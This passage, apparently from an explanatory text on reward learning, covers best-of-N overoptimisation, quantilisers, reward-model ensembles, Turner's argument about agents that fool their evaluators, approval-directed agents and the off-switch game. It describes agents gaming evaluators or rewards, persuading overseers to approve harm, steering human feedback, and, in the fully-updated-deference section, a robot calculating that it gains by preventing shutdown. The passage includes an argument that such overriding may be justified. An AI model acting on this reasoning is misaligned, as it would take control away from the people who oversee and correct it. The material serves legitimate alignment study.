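c(s, a) = the average of R + γV(s′) − V(s)

where γ is again the discount factor. This cancels any shaping. Divide the results by their overall size, the square root of the sum of their squares, which cancels any rescaling. Then take the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers. It runs from 0, for rewards that rank all policies identically, to 2, for exact opposites.

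In the earlier example with a start A, a halfway point B and a goal G, suppose the policy goes straight to the goal. Then c is 0 for the moves from A to B and from B to G, which leaves only the step back from B to A.

| Reward | V(A) | V(B) | c for B to A | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 0.9 | 1 | −0.19 | −1 |
| Potential-based bonus | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.19 | −1 |
| Flat bonus | 1.4 | 1 | 0.26 | 1 |

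The distance from the original reward is 0 for the potential-based bonus and 2 for the flat bonus. This fits the rewards' effects, since the flat bonus makes it best to move back and forth between A and B forever.

Most learned rewards fall in between. Suppose an agent chooses once among three options whose true rewards are 0, 1 and 3 and whose learned rewards are 0, 2 and 3, like the earlier episodes that an error-free rater's rankings could not distinguish. Subtracting the mean from each set of rewards and rescaling gives a distance of 0.38. The learned reward gives the middle option the same value as a gamble with a two-thirds chance of the best option and a one-third chance of the worst. In true reward, the gamble is worth 2 and the middle option only 1. An agent that switched from the gamble to the middle option would therefore lose a third of the range of true reward without lowering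 its learned reward.

Skalse and colleagues proved that the distance limits such losses in general. If an agent moves from one policy to another that the learned reward rates at least as highly, its loss of true return is at most

U × (best true return − worst true return) × distance

where U is a constant for the environment. There is a matching lower bound, so a large distance means that some such move really would be costly. The guarantee covers every pair of policies, so it still applies when a search stops partway.

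An earlier distance, EPIC, comes from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). It removes shaping from both rewards by averaging over states and actions drawn from a chosen distribution, then takes √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the resulting rewards. In that paper's experiments, a learned reward's distance from the true one predicted the return of policies trained on it, even in environments the reward had not been fitted to. EPIC needs no knowledge of how the environment works, so it compares rewards on transitions that may be impossible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that a learned reward is unreliable on such transitions because its training data contained nothing similar. Over 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, EPIC had a correlation of 0.78 with the loss from optimising the wrong reward, compared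 with 0.86 for the corresponding metric from Skalse and colleagues.

These distances are less reliable outside toy problems. On a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues had to use samples to estimate their distance, and they got 0.90 for a reward that differed from the true one only by shaping, when the correct value was 0. The estimated distances of four different rewards from the true one were still in the right order. A larger obstacle is that measuring a learned reward's error this way requires the true reward, which nobody can supply for a chatbot. These distances are most useful for studying reward-learning methods in simulation, or for checking whether two learned rewards agree.

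### The error that no selection rule can avoid

If tests can't certify a reward model, developers can try to choose answers in a way that tolerates its errors. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, found that the best any such method can do for a single prompt depends on two quantities.

The *squared reward error*, ε², is the average of (learned reward − true reward)² over answers from the reference policy. A developer would measure it by checking ordinary answers.

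*Coverage* describes how rarely the reference policy produces the answers one is hoping for. For a target policy π*, it is

C = the average of π*(y)/π_ref(y), over answers y drawn from π*

Suppose the reference policy answers a question correctly 5 percent of the time, and the target gives only those correct answers. Each correct answer is 20 times as probable under the target, so C is 20. A high C means poor coverage.

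Huang and colleagues proved that for any selection method there are cases in which it falls short of the target by at least

¼ √(C × ε²)

ε² is the squared error averaged over the reference policy's answers, and the error may be spread unevenly among them. With C = 20 and ε² = 0.01, all of the error could fall on the 5 percent of answers that matter. The squared error there would be 0.2, so the scores would be off by about 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. More computation cannot reveal this because the method has access only to the learned reward. Developers can reduce the loss only with a better reward model or a reference policy that produces good answers more often.

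Best-of-N doesn't reach this limit in general. Leaving out constants, and with rewards between 0 and 1, its shortfall is at most

C log(1/ε)/N + √(N × ε²)

The part that shrinks with N is the risk of not drawing a good answer. The other part comes from selection, and it grows because the winner's squared error is limited only by the sum of the squared errors of all N answers, each of which averages ε². For a fairly accurate reward model with ε = 0.01, and with C again equal to 20, the two parts balance at an N of about 440. Each is then about 0.21, while √(C × ε²) is only 0.045. Past that point, a larger search makes the guarantee worse. Huang and colleagues also constructed cases where the loss does grow at this rate, so the decline is not just a weakness of the proof.

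(These are worst cases. Best-of-N comes close to the limit when no single answer is much more probable under the target than C suggests, provided someone picks the right N.)

### A rule that stops trusting high scores

The trouble with best-of-N is that N does two jobs. A larger N finds better answers and also lets the reward model's errors count for more. Huang and colleagues separate the two with a method they call inference-time pessimism. It draws N answers and finds a cutoff λ at which the weights

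w = max(0, (score − λ)/β)

average exactly 1. It then goes through the answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, until one is accepted. Answers below the cutoff are never chosen, and above it the weight rises only in a straight line. Since scores have a maximum, no answer can become much more than 1/β times as probable as it was under the reference policy, however large N gets.

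Suppose 10 percent of a policy's answers are good, with a true quality of 0.8, and nearly all the rest are mediocre, with a true quality of 0.3. The reward model scores both kinds correctly. One answer in a thousand is flawed, with a true quality of 0 but a score of 1. Best-of-1,000 returns a flawed answer 63 percent of the time, and a large enough search nearly always does. With β = 0.05, the pessimistic rule's cutoff settles at 0.307, which gives a good answer a weight of 9.9 and a flawed one 13.9. The rule therefore returns a good answer 98.6 percent of the time and a flawed one 1.4 percent. Sampling more answers doesn't change these rates.

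The rule's performance depends heavily on β. At β = 0.0001, the cutoff rises to 0.9, only flawed answers clear it, and the rule does as badly as unlimited best-of-N. Huang and colleagues prove that the right β reduces the shortfall to the order of √(C × ε²), matching the limit, but that β depends on C and ε, which developers rarely know. For any fixed β, the guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, the rule needs roughly 1/β samples, or 20 in the example. Sampling in the same way from a policy with a KL penalty can take around e^(1/β) samples, or about 485 million for the same β.

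In the main experiment, several small language models answered school-level maths problems from GSM8K, and a weak reward model with 1.4 billion parameters scored their answers. With best-of-N, accuracy rose and then fell as N increased, while the reward model's score kept climbing. With the pessimistic rule, accuracy rose and levelled off. The next table gives the change in accuracy from a single answer to N = 8,192 for Phi-3-Mini, one of the language models.

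| Reward model | Best-of-N | Pessimistic rule |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-based, 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-based, 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The rule prevented a loss with the worst reward model, although its gain of 0.9 percent was within the margin of error. With the two best reward models it made no clear difference. Huang and colleagues say that many of the differences they found across all the tasks are not statistically significant. They also tuned β but not N, so a developer who stopped best-of-N at its peak would see a smaller gap between the methods. They suggest that maths with right-or-wrong answers favours best-of-N, because every correct answer is equally good and the target doesn't have to concentrate on a few rare ones. Judging whole proofs might show a larger difference, but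 they did not test this.

### Choosing less greedily

Soft best-of-N is a simpler change. It scores N answers as usual but picks answer i with probability

exp(t × score of i) / the sum of exp(t × score) over all N

At t = 0 this is a random choice, and as t grows it becomes ordinary best-of-N. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) tested the method on prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, with N up to 256 and a language model judging how harmless the chosen answers were. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-N got worse at large N, and the softer choice reduced the decline. Softening did not make up for the weak reward model, though, and harmlessness stayed close to its starting level at every setting. When the reward model has no errors, they find in their analysis that ordinary best-of-N is better, because softening then only makes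 good answers less likely to be chosen.

Aminian and colleagues' bound on the loss from best-of-N does not grow with N, which seems to contradict Huang and colleagues because the two papers measure error differently. Aminian and colleagues use the largest error on any possible answer, so a bigger search can't find an answer with a larger error. Huang and colleagues use the average error, which can be small even if there are rare, enormous mistakes. Developers can estimate the average error but not the largest.

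*Quantilisation*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in *Quantilizers* (2016), goes further and ignores differences among the top scores. A quantiliser ranks the reference policy's options by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, weighting each by its probability under the reference policy. With q = 0.1 and 1,000 sampled answers, it returns one of the 100 highest-scoring answers.

The method comes with a bound that needs no knowledge of what the harm is. No option becomes more than 1/q times as probable as before. So for any kind of harm, measured by a number that is never negative,

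expected harm under the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the reference policy

Suppose the reference policy does something disastrous once in a million decisions. Even if disasters get the highest proxy score, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 does it at most once in 10,000 decisions, whereas a maximiser could do it every time.

Here are all the rules on the invented example. The last three rows assume a very large sample, with settings that suit the example.

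| Rule | Chance of a flawed answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| A single answer | 0.1% | 0.35 |
| Best-of-40 | 3.9% | 0.76 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 63.2% | 0.29 |
| Soft best-of-N, t = 10 | 6.5% | 0.72 |
| Pessimistic rule, β = 0.05 | 1.4% | 0.79 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.1 | 1.0% | 0.79 |

Soft best-of-N is about 7.4 times as likely to choose each flawed answer as a good one, because an answer's weight grows exponentially with its score. The ratio is 1.4 for the pessimistic rule and 1 for the quantiliser. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N does nearly as well as any of these methods here, but it does much worse if N is too large.

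A quantiliser's safety depends on its reference policy. If the reference policy often does harm, the bound gives little protection, and if good options are much rarer than q, the quantiliser will seldom choose one. The bound also weakens quickly over repeated decisions. An agent that quantilises each of ten steps separately at q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of ten actions 10 billion times as probable as it is under the reference policy. Quantilising over complete plans keeps the factor at 10, but limits the agent to plans that the reference policy might generate in full.

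### Asking several reward models

Developers use an *ensemble* to try to find out which high scores are wrong, since none of these rules adds that information. They train several reward models on the same data from different random starting points, then use the lowest score or subtract a penalty for disagreement. If five models score an answer 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.2, the average is 0.74, but the minimum of 0.2 signals a possible problem.

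Coste and colleagues, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2024), tested this kind of cautious scoring with the gold-model method from Gao and colleagues, including runs in which a quarter of the training labels were wrong. It practically eliminated the decline in gold-model score in best-of-N. In reinforcement learning it reduced the decline, and adding a small KL penalty removed it.

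Taking the minimum score from several reward models, or penalizing their disagreement, relies on the models' errors being independent. If each of five models has a 20 percent chance of overrating a certain answer, and the errors are independent, all five overrate it only 0.03 percent of the time. But models trained on the same comparisons tend to learn the same shortcuts. If the longer answer was nearly always the better one in the data, all five will overrate a long and empty answer. The minimum score will then be high and the penalty for disagreement close to zero.

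*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles of reward models worked better when their members were pretrained separately (pretraining is the long initial training on general text) than when they differed only in the final stage of training. Both kinds beat single reward models, but neither eliminated reward hacking, because all the members shared some errors. Separate pretraining also takes a great deal of compute, and any ensemble multiplies the compute needed for each score by the number of models. Excellent but unusual answers also get lower scores, because reward models disagree about anything unfamiliar.

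### New labels where the errors are

People can catch a mistake that every reward model shares if they see it. In the invented example, someone checking random answers will need to look at about 1,000 to find one that is flawed. Someone checking the winners of best-of-1,000 searches will probably find one in the first two, because 63 percent of the winners are flawed. Optimisation brings out a reward model's errors very efficiently, so labelling the optimised policy's own outputs is an efficient way to find them.

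The developers then retrain the reward model and search again. In the work of Christiano and colleagues, this retraining let raters correct the agents during training. The PPO results from Malik and colleagues also support this approach, since reward models trained on different prompts from the policy's did badly regardless of their benchmark scores.

One round of retraining is seldom enough. Suppose it fixes the flaw, but another flaw occurs once in 10,000 answers. That flaw hardly mattered before, but the search now selects an answer with it whenever one appears, which is in about 10 percent of searches with N = 1,000. Each round removes the most common flaw that still earns a top score, and the remaining flaws are rarer and take a larger search to find, so larger searches need more labelling. Fresh labels also don't correct the raters' own errors, such as a preference for confident answers,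 and each round takes people's time. For a robot or a medical policy, someone has to run the flawed behaviour, at least in simulation, before anyone can label it.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

Caution about unfamiliar situations can also help when the reward is written by hand. *Inverse Reward Design*, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, gives the example of a robot that crosses terrain. The designer writes the reward with maps of grass and dirt paths in mind, but the robot later encounters lava. The reward does not cover lava, so a planner that follows it literally treats lava as harmless and sends the robot across.

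Inverse reward design starts from the fact that the designer chose the reward because it worked in the situations she considered. The agent therefore asks which true objectives would have made that choice a sensible one. It assumes that

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(b × true return of the resulting behaviour)

where the behaviour is what the written reward produces in the designer's original situations and b says how careful she was. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

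Suppose the designer could have written a reward that makes the agent avoid grass or one that makes it cross grass, and she chose the first. If grass is truly bad, avoiding it gives a return of 5 and crossing it gives 1. If grass is harmless, the returns are 5 and 7. With b = 1, she would choose the first reward 98 percent of the time if grass is bad and 12 percent of the time if it is harmless. An agent that began with even odds should now be 89 percent sure that grass is bad. Its beliefs about lava should not change, because the original maps contained no lava and the agent would behave the same way on them whatever lava is worth.

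An agent that is uncertain about the reward for entering lava may still enter it. Suppose that crossing one square of lava saves 3 points' worth of walking, and that the agent considers lava values of −10, 0 and 10 equally likely. The average lava value is 0, so a planner that maximises average reward crosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the agent plan cautiously, for instance by choosing the route whose worst plausible outcome is best. In the worst case, crossing scores 7 points less than the detour, so the agent takes the detour. In their small grid worlds, agents that planned this way entered lava much less often than agents that took the reward literally.

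The calculation is hard to scale because it compares the written reward with every other reward the designer might have written, and each comparison requires solving a planning problem. The agent must also know which situations the designer had in mind. Because the agent is cautious about everything new, a robot that avoids lava will also avoid a new bridge until someone tells it that bridges are fine. One response is to use assistance games, in which the agent can ask.

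## Should an agent search for plans its evaluator rates highly?

The methods in the last section mostly try to make a flawed score safer to search against. In the essay *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022), Alex Turner (TurnTrout) and Garrett Baker argued that designers shouldn't build agents that aim for a high score at all. They criticized a design in which an actor proposes plans and an evaluator rates them. If the actor's goal is a high rating, it gains by finding plans that fool the evaluator, so the evaluator has to be robust to every plan the actor can think of.

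### Two ways to raise a diligent child

Turner imagines a mother whose son misbehaves at school. She can make him care about working hard or about doing whatever she would rate as hard work. At first, both versions of the boy behave well. But as the second boy gets cleverer, he notices quirks in his mother's judgement. She slightly overrates plans that keep her son near the gym because she has a crush on the gym teacher, so he spends less time on his schoolwork. Eventually he discovers that a meaningless scribble on a blackboard would get an absurdly high rating. The first boy has no reason to look for such a scribble, because it wouldn't help him work hard.

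To say that an agent "wants" something here means that it chooses plans because it expects them to bring that thing about. The argument then has three premises:

1. The agent wants a high rating, and a good outcome matters to it only as a way to get one.
2. Some of the plans it could consider turn out badly but get higher ratings than any good plan.
3. The agent searches well enough to find the highest-rated plans.

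It follows that the agent will choose a bad plan.

The second premise is the optimiser's curse applied to a huge set of options. If a plan has 20 steps with ten choices at each, there are 10^20 possible plans. Even if only one in a trillion gets a high rating it doesn't deserve, there are 100 million such plans. Random search would need about a trillion attempts to find one, but an agent that understands the evaluator can look for them directly. Turner expects evaluators to fail even for simple goals, such as planting flowers or moving a strawberry, so he suspects the problem is the design rather than the difficulty of the goal. This is an intuition about very capable agents, and he offers no experiment to support it.

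The second premise is false in some domains. A rule that recognises checkmate is right about every chess position. An evaluator that gives 1 to a single prewritten plan and 0 to all others can't be exploited either. Turner accepts the second example and limits his claim to real-world plans that people could not have specified themselves.

He also doesn't object to every use of ratings. Someone might think of five ways to spend an afternoon and pick the one that sounds most fun. Their goal is to enjoy the afternoon, and they use the rating only to choose. Similarly, rewards can shape a policy during training without making the policy aim at reward.

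Whether the third premise holds depends on how the parts of a system interact. FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) discusses helper models that train or check a main system. The main system is more likely to exploit a helper when it is trained to raise the helper's output, or when it understands its own situation. Exploitation is less likely when the main system's goal is largely independent of that output, as when the helper is a tool that inspects a network for hidden goals. The risk also grows with the computing power available for finding an exploit.

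### The same score and a different amount of search

How much an agent chooses to search depends on whether it wants a good outcome or a high rating. In the earlier best-of-N example, one answer in a thousand was flawed but always got the highest score. Suppose an agent knows this but can't tell which answers are flawed. If it wants a good answer, it will stop after about 40 samples, when expected quality peaks. If it wants a high score, it will keep sampling even as expected quality falls, because another answer can never lower the highest score.

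One commenter on Turner's essay similarly argued that an agent can predict the results of using a certain method to generate plans, as well as the results of carrying out a particular plan. An agent that considered its method in this way would predict that ranking every possible plan will turn up one that fools it, and would choose a different method.

In a follow-up, Turner sketched a program that plans along these lines, with the goal of making diamonds. It starts with a plan to do nothing, generates five possible changes, and adopts the first one that it predicts will lead to more diamonds. It repeats this until it finds no further improvement. The program can still overrate a plan by accident, but it isn't searching for plans that it overrates.

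This protection requires the agent to know roughly how unreliable its ratings are. If the agent in the best-of-N example believed that only one answer in a million was flawed, it would expect the top-rated of 1,000 answers to have a quality of 2.28, but the actual quality would still be −2.32.

### Every planner has to compare plans

Turner's program also contains an evaluator, since it has to predict which of two plans will produce more diamonds. Some critics conclude that any useful planner does what he objects to. One commenter on Turner's essay argued that developers may well use planning in powerful systems and that nobody has an algorithm that can safely replace it. Unless planning proves ineffective, or developers agree to avoid it, researchers will have to make it safe. Turner replied that he doesn't object to planning, only to making the rating the agent's goal.

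The computer engineer Wei Dai expects that when developers compete, an agent that always picks the highest-rated plan will beat one that holds back. Turner expects the opposite, because the first agent has to spend effort defending its evaluator against its own search. The evidence from games partly supports each of them. Search without a policy prior failed in the experiments by Hamrick and colleagues, but longer search helped MuZero in Go. Holding back is an advantage only when the evaluator is unreliable on the extra plans that more search would find.

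Another commenter thought the dispute rested on an unrealistic idea of planning. They argued that predictions about the distant future are so uncertain that picking the highest estimate mostly selects noise, so practical agents will choose softly, making better plans more likely to be picked but not certain. Dai answered that this changes little when one option looks far better than another. If one of two options scores 10 points higher, the soft best-of-N rule with t = 1 chooses it 99.995 percent of the time. If a flawed objective makes avoiding shutdown look that much better, an agent that chooses softly will still almost always avoid shutdown.

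### Staying close to familiar plans

An agent could consider only plans like those that people already understand. Quantilisation does this by drawing plans from a reference policy, although Turner doubts that anyone can specify a suitable one for ambitious real-world tasks. He proposes instead that the agent decide which kinds of plan are worth thinking about. He says he usually considers at most three plans himself, and that generating them is most of the work.

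Considering only three plans doesn't make an agent safe, because the process that selects those three from all the possibilities may favour the wrong kind and lead the agent to choose badly.

Dai points out that people search narrowly and still fall for scams, cults and mistaken ideologies. Suppose one idea in a million is dangerously persuasive. Someone who considers 100,000 ideas in a lifetime has about a 10 percent chance of coming across one. An AI system that did as much thinking as a million such people would come across about 100,000 dangerous ones. Turner replies that in most such cases other people have designed the ideas to persuade, and that an agent with sensible goals will try to avoid misleading itself. Dai thinks many harmful ideas come from people sincerely trying to answer hard questions, and if he is right, an agent could adopt such ideas without deliberately deceiving itself.

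### An evaluator that keeps up

The evaluator may also improve as the agent does. Suppose an agent proposes making a DNA sequence and releasing it into a pond. An evaluator given only the sequence may be unable to work out what it does, while the agent has the reasoning that led to the choice. Critics of Turner's argument propose giving the evaluator that reasoning and even the agent's training history. A good evaluator would also reject plans that make the agent much more intelligent without improving the evaluator to match.

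Dai adds that an evaluator can refuse to judge. In one of Turner's examples, people have 5,000 years to assess a plan. Dai says he would spend the first 4,999 years improving his own abilities and return an error if he still couldn't assess the plan safely. He also compares the problem to running a charitable fund. Funders receive many proposals, some from people trying to exploit them, and respond by strengthening their checks. Turner accepts that funders must do this because such applicants exist, but he sees no reason to build a similar adversary into a system designed from scratch.

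Checking a plan is often easier than inventing one, which gives the evaluator an advantage. Turner argues that this advantage disappears when the agent knows how the evaluator works and is trying to fool it. He estimates a chance of about 95 percent that nobody will train an evaluator secure against an equally capable agent, and about 90 percent if the evaluator is somewhat more capable than the agent. These are personal estimates, but the attacks on KataGo show the concern is reasonable.

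However, an evaluator only needs to be right about the plans its agent can find. Rejecting unfamiliar plans reduces the number it must judge correctly, but it also rules out good plans that the evaluator can't assess.

### Goals can be wrong as well

Turner's preferred agent wants the outcome itself, so someone has to give it the right goal. One critic imagines a boy who almost has the right values. He values challenging work, so he enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Similarly, if an agent puts a picture of diamonds in front of its camera and its trainers reward it by mistake, they may teach it to want pictures of diamonds.

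Both designs therefore need good judgement during training, but Turner thinks the requirement is much looser for an agent that wants the outcome. He compares two people obsessed with diamonds, one with pink diamonds and the other with white. Their values differ, but both would make diamonds, whereas an agent that wants high ratings for diamond-making might make none. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural" and says it is easy to describe plausible training that doesn't need it.

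The description is plausible but hasn't been demonstrated, and the comparison with coloured diamonds assumes that training errors will be small and harmless. But the two kinds of agent do differ after training. An agent that wants high ratings keeps testing its evaluator for as long as it runs, so the evaluator has to judge each new plan correctly. An agent that wants the outcome doesn't test its evaluator in this way, though its goal still has to persist as it learns and changes.

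### When an objective leaves something out

In 2020 Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a result that applies to both learned reward models and hand-specified objectives. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, but the agent's objective covers only some of them. More of any attribute is always better for the person, but all of them draw on limited resources. As the agent pushes its objective towards its maximum, it drives the omitted attributes to their minimum, because the resources they use could raise the objective further.

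Suppose a hospital has 100 hours of staff time. It spends 20 on treatment and 20 on cleaning, and the other 60 are idle. An agent controls the schedule, and its objective counts only hours of treatment. The table shows the value to patients under two assumptions.

| Treatment | Cleaning | Value as a sum of logarithms | Value as a sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 5.99 | 8.94 |
| 80 | 20 | 7.38 | 13.42 |
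| 99 | 1 | 4.60 | 10.95 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 10.10 |

The agent helps at first because it uses idle time. After that, each extra hour of treatment is taken from cleaning. If the value is calculated with logarithms, it falls without limit as cleaning approaches zero. If it is calculated with square roots, it never falls below 10, which is still better than the starting point. Omitting an attribute is therefore disastrous only if losing nearly all of it does enough harm to outweigh the gains elsewhere.

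Omitting many features from an objective can be dangerous even if those features don't compete for resources. Suppose an objective ignores 30 features, each of which must be acceptable to avoid disaster. If half of the highest-rated outcomes are acceptable on each feature, independently, and the agent picks one of those outcomes at random, the chance that all 30 are acceptable is about one in a billion. Real features are not independent, and most plans leave most of the world unchanged, so the odds should be much better in practice. But they get worse as an agent becomes able to change more of the world at once.

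Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also showed that the person can do better if they update the objective over time or if the agent takes the omitted attributes into account. In the hospital example, an agent that had to leave cleaning at 20 hours would stop at a value of 7.38, close to the best possible 7.82. An agent that wants the outcome has the same problem if its goal is incomplete and it pursues that goal to the limit. Turner answers that a sensible agent wouldn't pursue any one quantity that far. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result also assumes that the agent measures its listed attributes correctly, so it doesn't cover an evaluator that considers everything but makes mistakes.

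### Rating the next action

Updating an objective requires people to stay involved. In 2014 Paul Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents*, which involve a person in every decision. The agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action after long consideration, then takes the one with the highest expected rating.

The overseer rates the next action rather than an outcome years away, which removes some dangerous incentives. An agent designed to earn as much money as possible may benefit from disabling its off switch. An approval-directed agent would disable the switch only if it expected the overseer to approve. Christiano also expected the failures to be mild. If the agent is cleverer than the overseer expects, some of its intelligence is wasted because the overseer can't see the merit of its best ideas. Designers could notice this and correct it by experiment.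 He suggested that the agent could help the overseer make better judgements.

Turner includes approval-directed agents among the designs that researchers should abandon, because the agent still aims for a high rating. He concedes that the danger is small when the agent has few actions to choose from. But an action could also be a written message. If a 300-word message allows only two choices for each word, there are about 2 × 10^90 possible messages, and some may persuade the overseer to approve something harmful. Approval-directed agents therefore seem safest when they choose from a short list of actions that the overseer understands, but this is also when they are least useful.

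### An agent that gains by asking

In an *assistance game*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalised in 2016, a person and a robot share the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot treats the person's actions as evidence about that reward, much as inverse reward design treats a written reward. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes the behaviour researchers hope for. An AI that decides to fill the universe with paperclips would ask people first and change its plans when they object. It would also let people switch it off or reprogram it, a property researchers call *corrigibility*. An agent with a fixed objective has a reason to resist reprogramming, because it would interfere with that objective.

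Uncertainty can remove this reason, as in this example based on the off-switch game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied. A robot has a plan that is worth 10 if it is good and −10 if it is bad. It can act immediately or wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. Being switched off is worth 0. If the robot thinks the plan has a 60 percent chance of being good, acting immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the person always decides correctly, waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the robot gains 4 on average by leaving the switch alone.

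But people make mistakes. If the person decides wrongly with probability e, and the plan is good with probability p, waiting is worth 10p − 10e.

| Chance that the plan is good | Act immediately | Wait, person never errs | Wait, person errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.5 |

If the plan is more likely to be good than bad, the robot gains by waiting only if the person's error rate is below the chance that the plan is bad. If the person errs 5 percent of the time, the robot should stop waiting once it is more than 95 percent sure the plan is good.

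### When the uncertainty runs out

The robot can reach that point quickly. Suppose it starts out 60 percent sure that its plan is good, and the person, who errs 5 percent of the time, approves the plan. Approval is 19 times as likely for a good plan as for a bad one, so the robot is now 96.6 percent sure. If she then reaches for the off switch, the robot treats this as a second independent judgement and goes back to 60 percent. Carrying on still has an expected value of 2, and stopping has a value of 0, so the robot has a reason to prevent her from switching it off. Critics call this the problem of *fully updated deference*, because the robot stops deferring once it has learned what it can from the person.

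One reply is that the robot should carry on if its beliefs are justified. In this example, the plan really has a 60 percent chance of being good, and stopping would lose value on average. If the robot understands people's mistakes and considers every objective they might have, it overrides them only when it expects to serve them better by doing so.

The objection is much stronger when the robot's model is wrong, as Ryan Carey argued in 2017. Suppose three people approve the plan and the robot treats their judgements as independent. It will put the chance that the plan is bad at about one in 10,000. But if all three relied on the same misleading report, their approvals are no stronger evidence than one approval, and the real chance is about one in 30. The robot would then ignore the off switch because of unjustified confidence. It would make a similar mistake if its model left out the person's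 real objective, since more evidence would only make it more certain of a wrong objective.

The robot's actions can also affect the evidence it learns from, so it has an incentive to steer people's answers if its learning process is riggable. An assistance game removes this incentive only if the robot believes that the reward is already fixed, so its actions can't change it. Even then, the robot can misread an answer it influenced unless its model accounts for that influence.
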